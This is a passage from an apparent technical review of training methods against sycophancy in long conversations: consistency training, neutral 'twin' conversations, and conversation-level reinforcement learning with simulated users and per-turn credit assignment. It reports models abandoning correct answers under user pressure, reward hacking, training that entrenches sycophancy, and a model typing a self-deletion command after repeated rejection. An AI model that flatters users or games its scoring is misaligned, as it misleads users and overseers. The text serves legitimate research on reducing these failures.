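If the user writes "there were 18 boxes, and it's still 418", the editor can cut only the second half and keep the number of boxes. The target can then be 432, and the reply fits the conversation. This version also shares the most text with the original, which matters for methods that compare internal states. In a summary of their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend such methods only where every token of the biased prompt has a clean counterpart.

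The bias is hard to remove from a message that contains only insistence. Deleting the opinion from "I still say it's 418" leaves an empty message, and a neutral replacement such as "Could you check that again?" is still a challenge. In Chua and colleagues' tests, "Are you sure?" alone made GPT-3.5 Turbo change half of its correct answers.

Arguments are even harder to handle. Suppose the user writes, before mentioning the extra box, that 17 × 25 is 425 and that taking away 7 gives 418. The method is reasonable, but the user should have taken away 17. If the editor deletes the argument as pressure, the training target won't address it, and the same editing rule might also delete a valid argument. If the argument stays, the teacher may repeat the error. To reliably tell valid arguments from flawed ones, the editor would have to know the answer already, and one of the main attractions of consistency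 training is that it doesn't require this.

The model's own concessions remain in this history, and editing the user's messages may make them more harmful. In the original conversation, "you may be right, I could have slipped" follows a user's insistence and could be politeness. After the edit, it follows a neutral message, so the model seems to have found a mistake by itself, which gives the teacher some reason to doubt 408. BCT has also failed against a wrong answer planted earlier in a conversation, as a later section describes. The developer could rewrite the model's replies too, but would then be writing both sides of the conversation.

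### Holding the model to its first answer

Reusing the model's first answer as the target at every turn requires no editing or extra text generation. The target also stays at 408 no matter how much the model has conceded, so the model gets practice at recovering.

The same rigidity makes this the worst of the four methods when an update is warranted. The target is still 408 after the user reports the eighteenth box. If the first answer was wrong, say 398, the model learns to defend 398 against a user who has shown the correct working. If the opening message already contained the user's opinion, the first answer may itself be biased. A benchmark that only counts changes of position would not detect these failures.

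Resetting the target to the model's latest answer whenever new evidence arrives works only if that answer is unbiased. In the example, the user gave the new information about 18 boxes in the same message that insisted again on 418, and the model answered that it wasn't sure. That answer may reflect the pressure as well as the evidence, so the reset still needs an unbiased reply for the third turn.

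### Running a twin conversation

The most thorough option is to replay the conversation with a different user, who supplies the same facts at the same turns but has no preferred answer. This user asks for 17 × 24, says thanks, and then writes "There were 18 boxes, not 17. What's the total now?" With *v*ₛ for the neutral user's messages and *z*ₛ for the untrained model's replies to them, the target is

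$$y^*_t=z_t\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid v_0,\,z_0,\,v_1,\,z_1,\,\dots,\,v_t)$$

From the third turn on, the twin should give 432. It is also unlikely to contain a concession, because nobody has pushed for one.

An experiment on distressed replies supports the idea that a model's replies stay unbiased in a long conversation if the user is neutral. Gautam and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it could end the conversation by typing a command to delete itself. When the user rejected every answer for 20 turns, the model typed the command in 42% of conversations about everyday requests and 47% of those about puzzles. It never did so in a control without rejections. Shah, who carried out this work, says the control user accepted each answer and moved on.

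Shah also tried a user who rejected every answer in an encouraging tone ("Great effort! You're getting closer!"). On the puzzles, self-deletion fell roughly fourfold, but the conversations that lasted to turn 20 ended with more distress than under plain rejection. Polite pushing may therefore leave much of the effect in place, so a twin user has to stop pushing altogether.

The main weakness of the twin is that the two conversations diverge. For example, the user may have recounted the boxes only because the model had expressed doubt. The model expresses no doubt in the twin, so the developer has to script the discovery, and nothing earlier in the conversation prompts it. After ten turns, the model may have asked a question in the original conversation that never came up in the twin, so the user's answer would not fit there.

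The target also lacks a retraction, because the twin never conceded anything. The model under pressure has said that it might have made a mistake, but the twin's reply is just "The total is now 432". Training on such targets may teach a model to return to a sound position without admitting that it had left it. To get an honest correction, the developer would have to add it to the target, for example by giving a language model the actual history and having it rewrite the reply.

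The extra work is a smaller problem. Every conversation needs its own twin, which roughly doubles the number of model replies, and a language model or a person has to write the neutral messages. The developer does this once for a fixed dataset, but has to keep producing new twins if the model generates new conversations throughout training.

### A conversation that has no clean version

All four methods assume that someone can separate the facts from what the user wants to hear. Suppose a user asks for help with a business plan for a bakery. Over the next few turns, she explains that her weekend market stall sells out by noon, that her savings would last eight months, that her manager has passed her over for promotion twice, and that her husband is nervous about the idea. She has found premises with a lease she can leave after six months. The model calls the plan "wonderful" and "brave" during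 these turns. In the tenth turn, she writes that she will resign on Friday and asks what the model thinks.

Nearly every sentence here contains both a fact and a clue to her hopes. The stall selling out is evidence of demand, and she mentions it because it supports the plan. Her unhappiness at work shows which answer she wants, but it is also a good reason to leave. Even her wish is relevant, because whether someone should open a bakery depends partly on how much she wants to run one.

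Suppose a user who has spent months preparing to open a bakery asks the model whether she should resign from her job. If the developer asks her original question in a new conversation, the model will give advice about a business plan without knowing about her savings or lease. Editing out everything that reveals her hopes would leave very little of the conversation. The model's first reply, perhaps about ovens and rent, took no position on resigning, so it can't be used to check whether the later advice is consistent. A twin user with the same facts and no hopes is hard to imagine, since someone who didn't want to open a bakery would not have spent months preparing for it. The developer could have the twin ask on behalf of a friend, but advice about a third person is a different task and may reasonably be blunter.

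Some replies are still better than others. A sound one might point out that a busy Saturday stall is weak evidence about weekday trade, and that eight months of savings is short for a new shop. The six-month exit from the lease is a good reason to be less worried. But there is no version of the conversation from which the untrained model would produce this reply without being influenced by the user's hopes.

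A partial substitute is a conversation with a second user who has the same facts but hopes to be talked out of the plan. The difference between the two replies would show how far the model follows the user's wishes. Graders also judge better when they see both sides of a dispute next to each other, as a later section reports. But each user's hopes may bias the reply, so neither reply can serve as the unbiased one, and a loss that pulls them together doesn't determine what the shared reply should be. Some difference is also justified because the two people want different things.

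This gap matters because models in Yang and colleagues' tests agreed most readily on personal choices. Clean targets are easiest to build for arithmetic, but they are least useful there for training current models.

### Training against repeated rejection

The distress experiment is also the closest multi-turn test of a clean target, and most of its targets came from asking the original question in a new conversation. Gautam and colleagues drew the training conversations from 50 everyday requests and 15 puzzles. A second model scored each reply for distress from 0 to 10, and the researchers made a training case from the conversation history before each reply that scored 5 or more, which gave them 1,868 cases. Where a fresh answer didn't suit the conversation, another model adjusted its tone. The researchers mixed these cases with an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples,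 and trained a control model on 1,868 ordinary examples alone.

| Gemma 3 27B, from Gautam and colleagues | Untrained | Ordinary instructions | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed replies at turn 20, everyday requests (%) | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Distressed replies at turn 20, puzzles (%) | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Mean distress score over 20 turns, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 |
| Conversations with self-deletion, everyday requests (%) | 42 | 18 | 2 |
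| Conversations with self-deletion, puzzles (%) | 47 | 9 | 0 |
| Suggested wrong answers resisted (%) | 65.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 |

The test conversations used new requests and puzzles, so the model had not just memorised calm answers to particular questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, the control, explains a good part of the improvement on puzzles but made distress at turn 20 more common on everyday requests, so the consistency targets clearly had their own effect.

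The experiment's design favored its method of building targets, though. The rejections contained no information, so the right answer at turn 20 was the same as at turn 1, and an answer to the opening question was unlikely to miss anything. If a user had mentioned an eighteenth box at turn 12, a target built from the opening question would have missed it. Shah quotes a reply the trained model gave after 13 rejections, in which it works through the puzzle's algebra again and gets the right answer. That works when the user gives no reason for the rejection, but it would be a poor response to a real correction.

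The small gain in resistance to suggested wrong answers is weak evidence of less sycophancy. The gain is just under 6 points on 400 questions, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points by Shah's estimate, and part of it probably doesn't come from resisting the user. On the 200 questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, the untrained model gave no readable answer 26 times, compared with 8 after BCT and 3 in the control. BCT gained 8.5 points on those questions, and the 18 additional readable answers make up 9% of the 200. For comparison, Shah reports a gain of 12.2 points from BCT trained directly on sycophancy data.

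On the biases that Chua and colleagues had studied, the average biased reasoning rate rose slightly after the distress training, from 30.9% to 33.0% (Shah's account gives 32.4%). Most kinds of bias barely changed, but the rate rose by 14.4 points when the prompt contained a misleading argument and by 3.6 points when it contained a distracting fact. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with whatever the user proposes. That is harmless when the user proposes nothing, but it is a problem when the user gives a plausible argument for 418. The training may also have affected how the model handles harmful requests, but the paper's account is inconsistent. The main text gives 87% as the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training, while the appendix gives it as the share that the model refused.

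Before training anything, Shah tested whether cleaning the history would be enough. He took conversations in which the distress score had reached 6 by turn 5 or turn 10, and had all of the model's earlier replies rewritten in a calm tone with their factual content intact. The user then kept rejecting the model's replies. Within 5 to 7 turns the score was back at 5 or higher, and it rose faster after more thorough rewriting. Replacing the earlier replies with positive self-talk failed in much the same way. Shah concludes that being rejected produces the model's distress anew, and that the distress is not stored in the history.

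If sycophancy works similarly, deleting the model's concessions from a history won't keep later replies free of sycophancy for long while the user's insistence remains. This would be less of a problem for building targets than for fixing conversations, because a target has to be good for only one turn, and a developer could delete the concessions again before generating the next target. Shah didn't try this. It is also unclear how far distress resembles yielding, since a model can give up a correct answer in a calm tone.

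### When the clean reply is already sycophantic

Every method so far depends on the untrained model behaving well in the clean context. Let *a* be the share of sycophantic replies in the clean context and *b* the share in the biased one. If BCT works perfectly, the model's behaviour in the biased context becomes the same as in the clean one, so the rate changes by

$$\Delta=a-b$$

With *a* = 5% and *b* = 40%, training removes 35 points of sycophancy. If a concession left in the "clean" history raises *a* to 35%, training removes only 5 points. If *a* is higher than *b*, training makes the model more sycophantic.

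Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) tested what consistency training does to models that already have a serious flaw. They built 108 "model organisms", open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to show one kind of bad behaviour. They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs (25%). Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad advice) usually became less frequent. Reliance on misleading patterns in the data showed no overall trend.

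| Results of 20 runs each, from Africa and Mani | ACT: runs that reduced the flaw (%) | ACT: mean change (points) | BCT: runs that reduced the flaw (%) | BCT: mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100 | −55.2 | 95 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95 | −17.2 | 95 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | 30 | +9.5 | 70 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10 | +18.8 | 35 | +10.0 |

The ACT result for sycophancy is statistically solid, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as BCT's 7 runs out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

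To find an explanation, Africa and Mani mainly studied the five other methods, in which the model produces its own training examples, for instance by choosing the most confident of three replies or revising a draft. Choosing the highest-scoring reply increases a flaw if high-scoring replies show it more often, but in most of their measurements the score was only weakly related to the flaw. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single reply with no selection worked about as well as choosing among many. They therefore think the main cause is a change in the overall mix of texts the model learns from.

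Sycophancy only partly fits this account. Training on one unselected reply left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points on average), while choosing the most confident reply raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani suggest that rewarding consistency strengthens sycophancy because a sycophantic model praises and agrees in much the same words every time, whereas reward hacks vary from one attempt to the next. They also report that the training examples produced by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That comparison is suggestive, but similarity between two models does not show that sycophancy stays stable when the prompt changes.

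BCT and ACT don't choose among replies, so their results need a different explanation. Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduce sycophancy, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose clean replies are usually sound, while the model organisms were so sycophantic that even their clean replies often showed it.

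This warning is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit the experiment very well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the biased prompt, the user claims that it is 14 (it is 7) and asks whether that's right. The clean prompt offers no answer to agree with, so a reply to it can't be sycophantic in the sense that the test measures. Even if it could, matching a flawed reply would explain why sycophancy didn't fall, but it would explain a rise only if the clean replies were more sycophantic than the biased ones.

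Damage to the models may be part of the answer. After ACT and BCT, average MMLU scores were 28.2% and 25.7%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Guessing gives 25%. The judge in the GCD test could only say that the model agreed with the user or corrected the user, so it had to classify even a confused reply as one or the other. The MMLU figures may be unreliable, because another table in the same appendix puts Mistral 7B at 24.9% with the other five methods, which is inconsistent with the averages for those methods.

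The GCD task is also far from the behaviour of an ordinary assistant. Africa and Mani made the models sycophantic by training them on only about 20 examples in which a user offers a correct answer and the model confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, doing so 77.6% of the time on average before any consistency training. Sycophancy therefore had little room to rise further, and a run with no change counts as not reducing it. The starting model also mattered. With the five other methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani don't give this comparison for BCT and ACT.

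In Gautam and colleagues' single-turn tests on five ordinary instruction-tuned models, by contrast, ACT cut the biased reasoning rate on MMLU from between 20% and 52% to 2% or less in every model. BCT had much less effect, and in Qwen3-8B the rate rose from 19.8% to 24.5%. So the GCD study is weak evidence that consistency training makes a typical chat model more sycophantic. It is better evidence that the outcome depends on the model's state before training, and Africa and Mani sensibly advise reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing for it again afterwards.

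In a long conversation, a model with a low overall rate of sycophancy can still have a high rate in the context used to generate the target reply. Examples of such contexts are an edited history that contains "you may be right, I could have slipped" and ten turns of shared enthusiasm about a bakery. Developers can check for this before training by sampling replies to the clean and the biased history at each turn and comparing *a* with *b*. If the model concedes about as often with the clean history as with the biased one, the per-turn loss provides no useful training signal.

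## Training on whole conversations with reinforcement learning

A per-turn consistency loss needs a history that the model responds well to, and the bakery conversation has none. Reinforcement learning can still use that conversation because it trains on a grader's score instead of a clean target.

### The training loop

For the stock example, one round of training could go like this:

1. The developer picks a scenario. It contains an opening message ("What is 17 × 24?"), the true facts, and private instructions for the user simulator, such as "insist on 418 for four turns without giving a reason".
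2. The current model answers the opening message, and the simulator reads the answer and writes the next user message. They alternate until they reach a turn limit or the simulated user gives up.
3. The model and the simulator repeat the conversation several times from the same opening and instructions. Both choose their words partly at random, so the model may hold out in one conversation and concede in another.
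4. The grader, which knows the true facts, gives each transcript one score.
5. An update makes the model's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

The updated model then produces new conversations for the next round. With five turns per conversation and eight conversations per scenario, each scenario requires 40 model replies, 32 simulated user messages and 8 grades per round.

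*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses this loop to train the persuader instead. The simulated listener and the judge are both fixed copies of Qwen3-14B. Conversations last up to six turns in training and ten in testing, and end early if the listener rejects the proposal three times. A persuader trained this way could serve as a demanding simulated user for training a model to resist persuasion.

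### State, action and return

In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state at turn *t* is the conversation so far, *h*ₜ, and the action is the model's whole reply, *y*ₜ. The user simulator *U* then writes the next message, *u*ₜ₊₁. For a scenario *x*, the probability of a whole conversation τ is

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-2}U(u_{t+1}\mid h_t,y_t,x)$$

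The return at a turn is the total reward from that turn onward. If the only reward is the grade at the end, *R*(τ, *x*), every turn has the same return. Training maximises the expected grade, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(\tau,x)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The gradient of the expected grade is

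$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(\tau,x)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Bigr]$$

The simulator's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The developer can therefore use any language model to simulate the user, without training it or knowing its probabilities. The final grade multiplies the gradient term for every reply, including the first. Unlike per-turn training, this makes an early hedge less likely if it tends to lead to a later concession.

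Multiplying by the raw grade makes learning noisy, because a grade of 0.6 may be good for a hard scenario and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each conversation only with others from the same scenario. For *G* conversations with grades *R*₁ to *R*_G, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of conversation *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model keeps to 408 in one conversation (grade 1), concedes but recovers in another (0.8), and ends on 418 in two more (0 each). The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so the advantages are about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. In the second conversation, the concession and the recovery both get the positive advantage of 0.77. The next section covers ways to divide the score among turns.

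*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) gives the full GRPO objective for single replies. In a conversation, the advantage applies to every token the model wrote, in all of its replies:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t,j}\min\Bigl(\rho_{i,t,j}\,A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,j},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

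Here |τᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in conversation *i*, and ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip limits the size of each update. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good conversation stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely. The sum leaves out the user's messages because they serve only as context.

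If every conversation in a group gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that scenario. Plain multiplication would therefore be a poor training task for current models, which almost never give in on simple facts. The simulator's instructions should also stay the same within a group. Otherwise, a conversation may score well only because its simulated user gave up early.

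### What the whole-conversation score can teach

Some useful behaviours improve the model's answer only later in the conversation. Suppose that 30% of users who insist on 418 have found an eighteenth box but will mention it only if asked. A model that keeps answering 408 is right in the other 70% of cases, so its average grade is 0.7. If the model asks "How did you get 418?", it learns about the box when there is one and can always give the right answer. Even if the grader deducts 0.1 for the extra turn, the average grade is 0.9. A per-turn consistency loss would discourage the question, because the user in the clean version hasn't proposed a number and the model has no reason to ask about one.

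Early flattery can cause a similar problem. In the bakery conversation, the model calls the plan "wonderful" long before the user asks whether to resign. If the model would call it that even without the user's cues, a consistency loss does not discourage the praise. But the praise makes it harder for the model to warn her later without contradicting itself. If conversations with less early praise more often end in sound advice, and the grader rewards sound advice, reinforcement learning will reduce the praise.

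A grader can also reward honest retractions, which clean targets don't contain. For example, it can score "I was wrong to doubt 408" higher than a reply that returns to the right answer without acknowledging the mistake.

The best evidence that multi-turn training improves recovery from mistakes comes from coding and a simple grid game. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training by having both versions choose the next step in the same situations. The trained version chose the better step in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the step, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained version completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

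If dialogue works the same way, conversation-level training would make models better at taking back concessions but not necessarily less likely to make them. That would be a serious limitation, because Yang and colleagues found that models usually concede the first time a user pushes back, and a real user may leave right after the concession.

Another limit of reinforcement learning is that it can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If the model never retracts a concession in any of its sampled conversations, there is no retraction to reward. BCT doesn't have this problem, because its training target can be a reply that the model would almost never give under pressure.

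A score for the outcome can also reward the wrong social skill. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both sides of conversations between people with conflicting goals, and gave each participant one score at the end. Of the social skills they measured, willingness to compromise improved especially strongly. Compromise is useful when two neighbours share a garden, but if they disagree about whether a sum is 408 or 418 and one of them is right, settling on 413 gives a wrong answer.

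### What the simulated user must vary

If the simulated user always gives up after two objections, the model isn't trained to handle a third. If every conversation lasts exactly five turns and the grader scores only the last reply, the model may learn to agree for four turns and correct itself in the fifth. Varying the number of turns and grading earlier replies make this strategy less rewarding. Zhu and colleagues found that varying the turn limit during training also made their agents perform more reliably when they had few turns.

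The simulated user's tone should vary independently of whether the user is right. If all the rude users in training are wrong and all the polite ones are right, the model can score well by relying on tone. Arguments should vary too. Some users should only insist, some should give a plausible but flawed calculation, such as 17 × 25 minus 7, some should give a valid correction, and some should combine a valid correction with a wrong conclusion. The simulator should also respond to what the model writes, since Tang and colleagues' adaptive user made DeepSeek V4 Pro collapse far more often than fixed scripts did.

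A language model asked to play such a user may not behave realistically. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models play customers in conversations with a merchant's assistant. In the real conversations, 51% of customers gave their contact details. The simulated customers did so in 6% to 80% of conversations, depending on the model playing them.

Simulated users can also be sycophantic. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of counselling. A simulated user who gives up 418 just as easily would make a model look firm even if it would yield to more pressure.

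### Keeping a stubborn model from winning

If the user is wrong in every training conversation, a model that never changes its answer gets the highest possible score. To prevent this, training can include a share *q* of conversations in which the user is right. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model's first answer is right except where the user corrects it. A model that never changes its answer then scores 1 − *q* on average, and one that always adopts the user's answer scores *q*. With *q* = 0.5, both score 0.5, while a model that weighs the evidence can score close to 1.

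Users who are right must also give better reasons than users who are wrong. If both groups only insist, and half of the users are right, the model learns that insistence is a fairly good sign of a correct answer, which gives it good reason to defer whenever it can't check the answer itself. To prevent this, the developer can write pairs of scenarios with the same opening, tone and persistence. In one, the user only repeats 418, while in the other the user also mentions an eighteenth box, which makes the right answer 432. Because the scenarios differ only in the new fact, the model can't score well on both by reacting to the pressure. Some scenarios should also start with a wrong answer from the model, such as 398. The model should respond to an unsupported objection by redoing the multiplication rather than adopting the user's number.

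*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) supports training on a mixture of misleading and corrective persuasion. After DPO on examples of both, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy under misleading persuasion on safety questions rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. The paper reports that the mixture also made the model more receptive to corrections, while training it only to resist did not. However, DPO learns from fixed pairs of replies, so this doesn't show whether the balance would hold when a model learns from its own conversations.

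### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have used conversation-level scores to train an assistant against a user who keeps pushing. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of this setup.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a simulated user on multi-turn conversations and rewarded each turn separately. A judge checked whether each message fitted the persona of a patient, a student or a conversation partner. They trained the simulated user, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of GRPO that uses a second network to predict future rewards. Relative to the untrained model, the average consistency score rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for conversation partners. It stayed high as conversations grew to as many as 60 turns.

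This is encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning can stop a model from drifting in a long conversation. But a persona is fixed in advance, whereas a factual position should change when the evidence does. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective, so an assistant trained with a similar reward could keep a position that it should give up.

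Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, included a safeguard against stubbornness, but they trained on single replies with one reward each. Their 800 groups of prompts cover mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each question has two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. A user claiming some degree of authority always pushes the same answer, which agrees with one passage and contradicts the other. A model that ignores the evidence therefore does badly on one of the two passages.

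Their GRPO reward has five parts:

- how little the reply contradicts the model's answer to the same passage without pressure
- whether the reply follows from that answer
- whether the reply takes the passage's side when the user contradicts it
- a penalty for hedging or agreeing with the user's opinion
- factual correctness, in mathematics and physics only

Every comparison uses an unpressured reply, so this method still needs a version of each prompt without the pressure. On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by about 16 to 17 points in all five models, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Under authority pressure, the models already kept their stance in over 94% of cases on average, so this rate rose by only 1 to 2 points.

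Removing the penalty for hedging and agreement raised the combined measure of both from 0 to 0.29, which suggests the other four parts leave room for evasive replies. But the penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, so it can discourage justified agreement. Some of the results are also unreliable. The paper reports that the model scored −0.78 after the initial supervised training on a measure it defines as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative.

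Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, did give each conversation a single score. Their model chooses between countering the user, asking for clarification and aligning with the user's view. The simulated user states a belief once and then only answers clarifying questions. The conversation ends as soon as the model counters or aligns, so it spans several turns only if the model asks something, and the user never pushes back against the final answer. The score is

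$$R=\eta\,\mathrm{acc}-\alpha\,n_{\text{clarify}}-\beta\,n_{\text{counter}}\,[\text{no hint}]-\gamma\,\mathrm{syc}\,[\text{hint}]$$

The model gains η for a correct answer and loses α for each question, β for contradicting a user who gave no hint, and γ for agreeing with a hint. Ranaldi and Pucci sampled several conversations for each query, found the sequence of actions with the highest average score, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversation that followed that sequence. The table gives results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

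| Results on MMLU-Redux (%), from Ranaldi and Pucci | Accuracy with hint, untrained | Accuracy with hint, DPO | Accuracy with hint, new policy | Followed hint, untrained | Followed hint, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 44 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 41 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.5 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 50 | 9 |

DPO gives most of the improvement in accuracy, and the new policy adds another 3 to 4 points. Gemma's 63.5% accuracy and 50% rate of following hints can't come from the same set of questions, because the hints are wrong and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Since every hint is wrong, the model can also reject them all without penalty. The queries without hints, a third of the total, discourage needless contradiction but don't teach the model to accept a valid correction.

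The penalties affect the model's behavior. On questions with false premises, Llama-3-8B began by asking for clarification in 72% of cases when the penalties for asking questions and agreeing were both low. When the penalty for agreeing was raised, it countered first in 68% of cases.

Two other methods use reinforcement learning but don't generate whole conversations. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes training that starts after the model has given a correct answer and the user has challenged it. The reward covers the final answer and each reasoning step leading to it.

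Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled 64 replies to each question. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction of how common the answers would be. The main part of the reward was higher for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted, so the method needed no answer key. On 100 true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%.

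Mytsyk and colleagues also trained on five-turn conversations adapted from SYCON Bench, but they split each one into five separate examples. They wrote the assistant's earlier replies themselves and kept its position the same throughout, so that the model wouldn't learn from examples of yielding. The model therefore got no practice at recovering from a concession.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's significant advances, but a new model combines many changes, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

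There also appears to be no direct comparison of conversation-level reinforcement learning with consistency training. Mytsyk and colleagues again provide the nearest comparison. Their reinforcement learning method reduced sycophancy about as much as supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers, but used considerably more computing power.

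## Assigning credit to individual turns

Conversation-level GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, so a concession and the recovery from it get equal credit. If a grader scores each turn separately, training can give each reply its own advantage. Several methods can be used to calculate this advantage, and the same reply can get a positive value under one and a negative value under another.

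### Four conversations with one score each

Suppose the model has the stock conversation four times. The user insists on 418 throughout and never mentions an extra box, so 408 is right at every turn. Each reply scores 1 if it holds to 408 and 0 if it gives in.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
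| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If each conversation gets only its average as a score, the group mean is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.3 for A, −0.3 for B, −0.1 for C and +0.1 for D. (Dividing by the standard deviation would change the sizes but not the signs.) Training therefore makes D's final concession (+0.1) more likely, and makes C's recovery in the fifth turn (−0.1) and B's two sound opening replies (−0.3) less likely.

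These errors are noise rather than a consistent bias. B and C score the same for four turns, then C's recovery is punished less than B's last concession, and A's last reply gets more credit than D's. Over enough conversations, training favors the better ending. But a training group may contain only four or eight conversations, and each reply's credit also depends on chance variation in all the other turns.

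### Counting only what comes after

A reply can't affect rewards that the model earned before it. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the reward at turn *t* of conversation *i*, with turns numbered from 0 to *T* − 1 in the formulas and *G* conversations in the group. The return from turn *t* onward, and the advantage based on it, are

$$F_{i,t}=\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,r_{i,s},\qquad A^{\text{onward}}_{i,t}=F_{i,t}-\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}F_{k,t}$$

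The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the returns at the fifth turn are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. C's recovery now gets +0.5 and D's concession −0.5, so both have the right sign.

Leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average update. For a reward at an earlier turn *s* < *t*,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_s\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r_s\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)\Bigr]=0,$$

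because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1. The earlier rewards contribute only noise.

B's first reply still gets the blame for what follows. Its return is 2 against a mean of 3.5, so its advantage is −1.5, the same as for B's first concession two turns later. Some of that blame could be fair if, for example, B's first reply was only "It's 408", while A's showed the working and left the user less to argue with. Four conversations are too few to distinguish such an effect from chance.

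The method also needs rewards at individual turns. If the grader gives only a final grade, the undiscounted return is the same at every turn, so the method has no effect.

### Counting only the turn's own reward

To stop blaming B's opening replies, the developer can compare each reward with the mean of all 20 rewards in the group:

$$A^{\text{own}}_{i,t}=r_{i,t}-\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}r_{k,s}$$

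Every sound reply now gets +0.3 and every concession −0.7. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) uses this estimator and divides the result by the standard deviation of the conversation averages. Each conversation's average credit is the same as it was with a single score, so the method only redistributes credit among the turns. In conversation B, for example, two advantages of +0.3 and three of −0.7 average −0.3.

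However, the first replies in A and B now get identical credit, even if the working shown in A's is why the dispute went better. A grader may also give 0 to a clarifying question such as "How did you get 418?" because it doesn't state an answer, although it could uncover an eighteenth box. This estimator drops the rewards that come after a turn, which affect the average update, unlike the rewards before it.

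### Mixing the estimators

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, combine the two:

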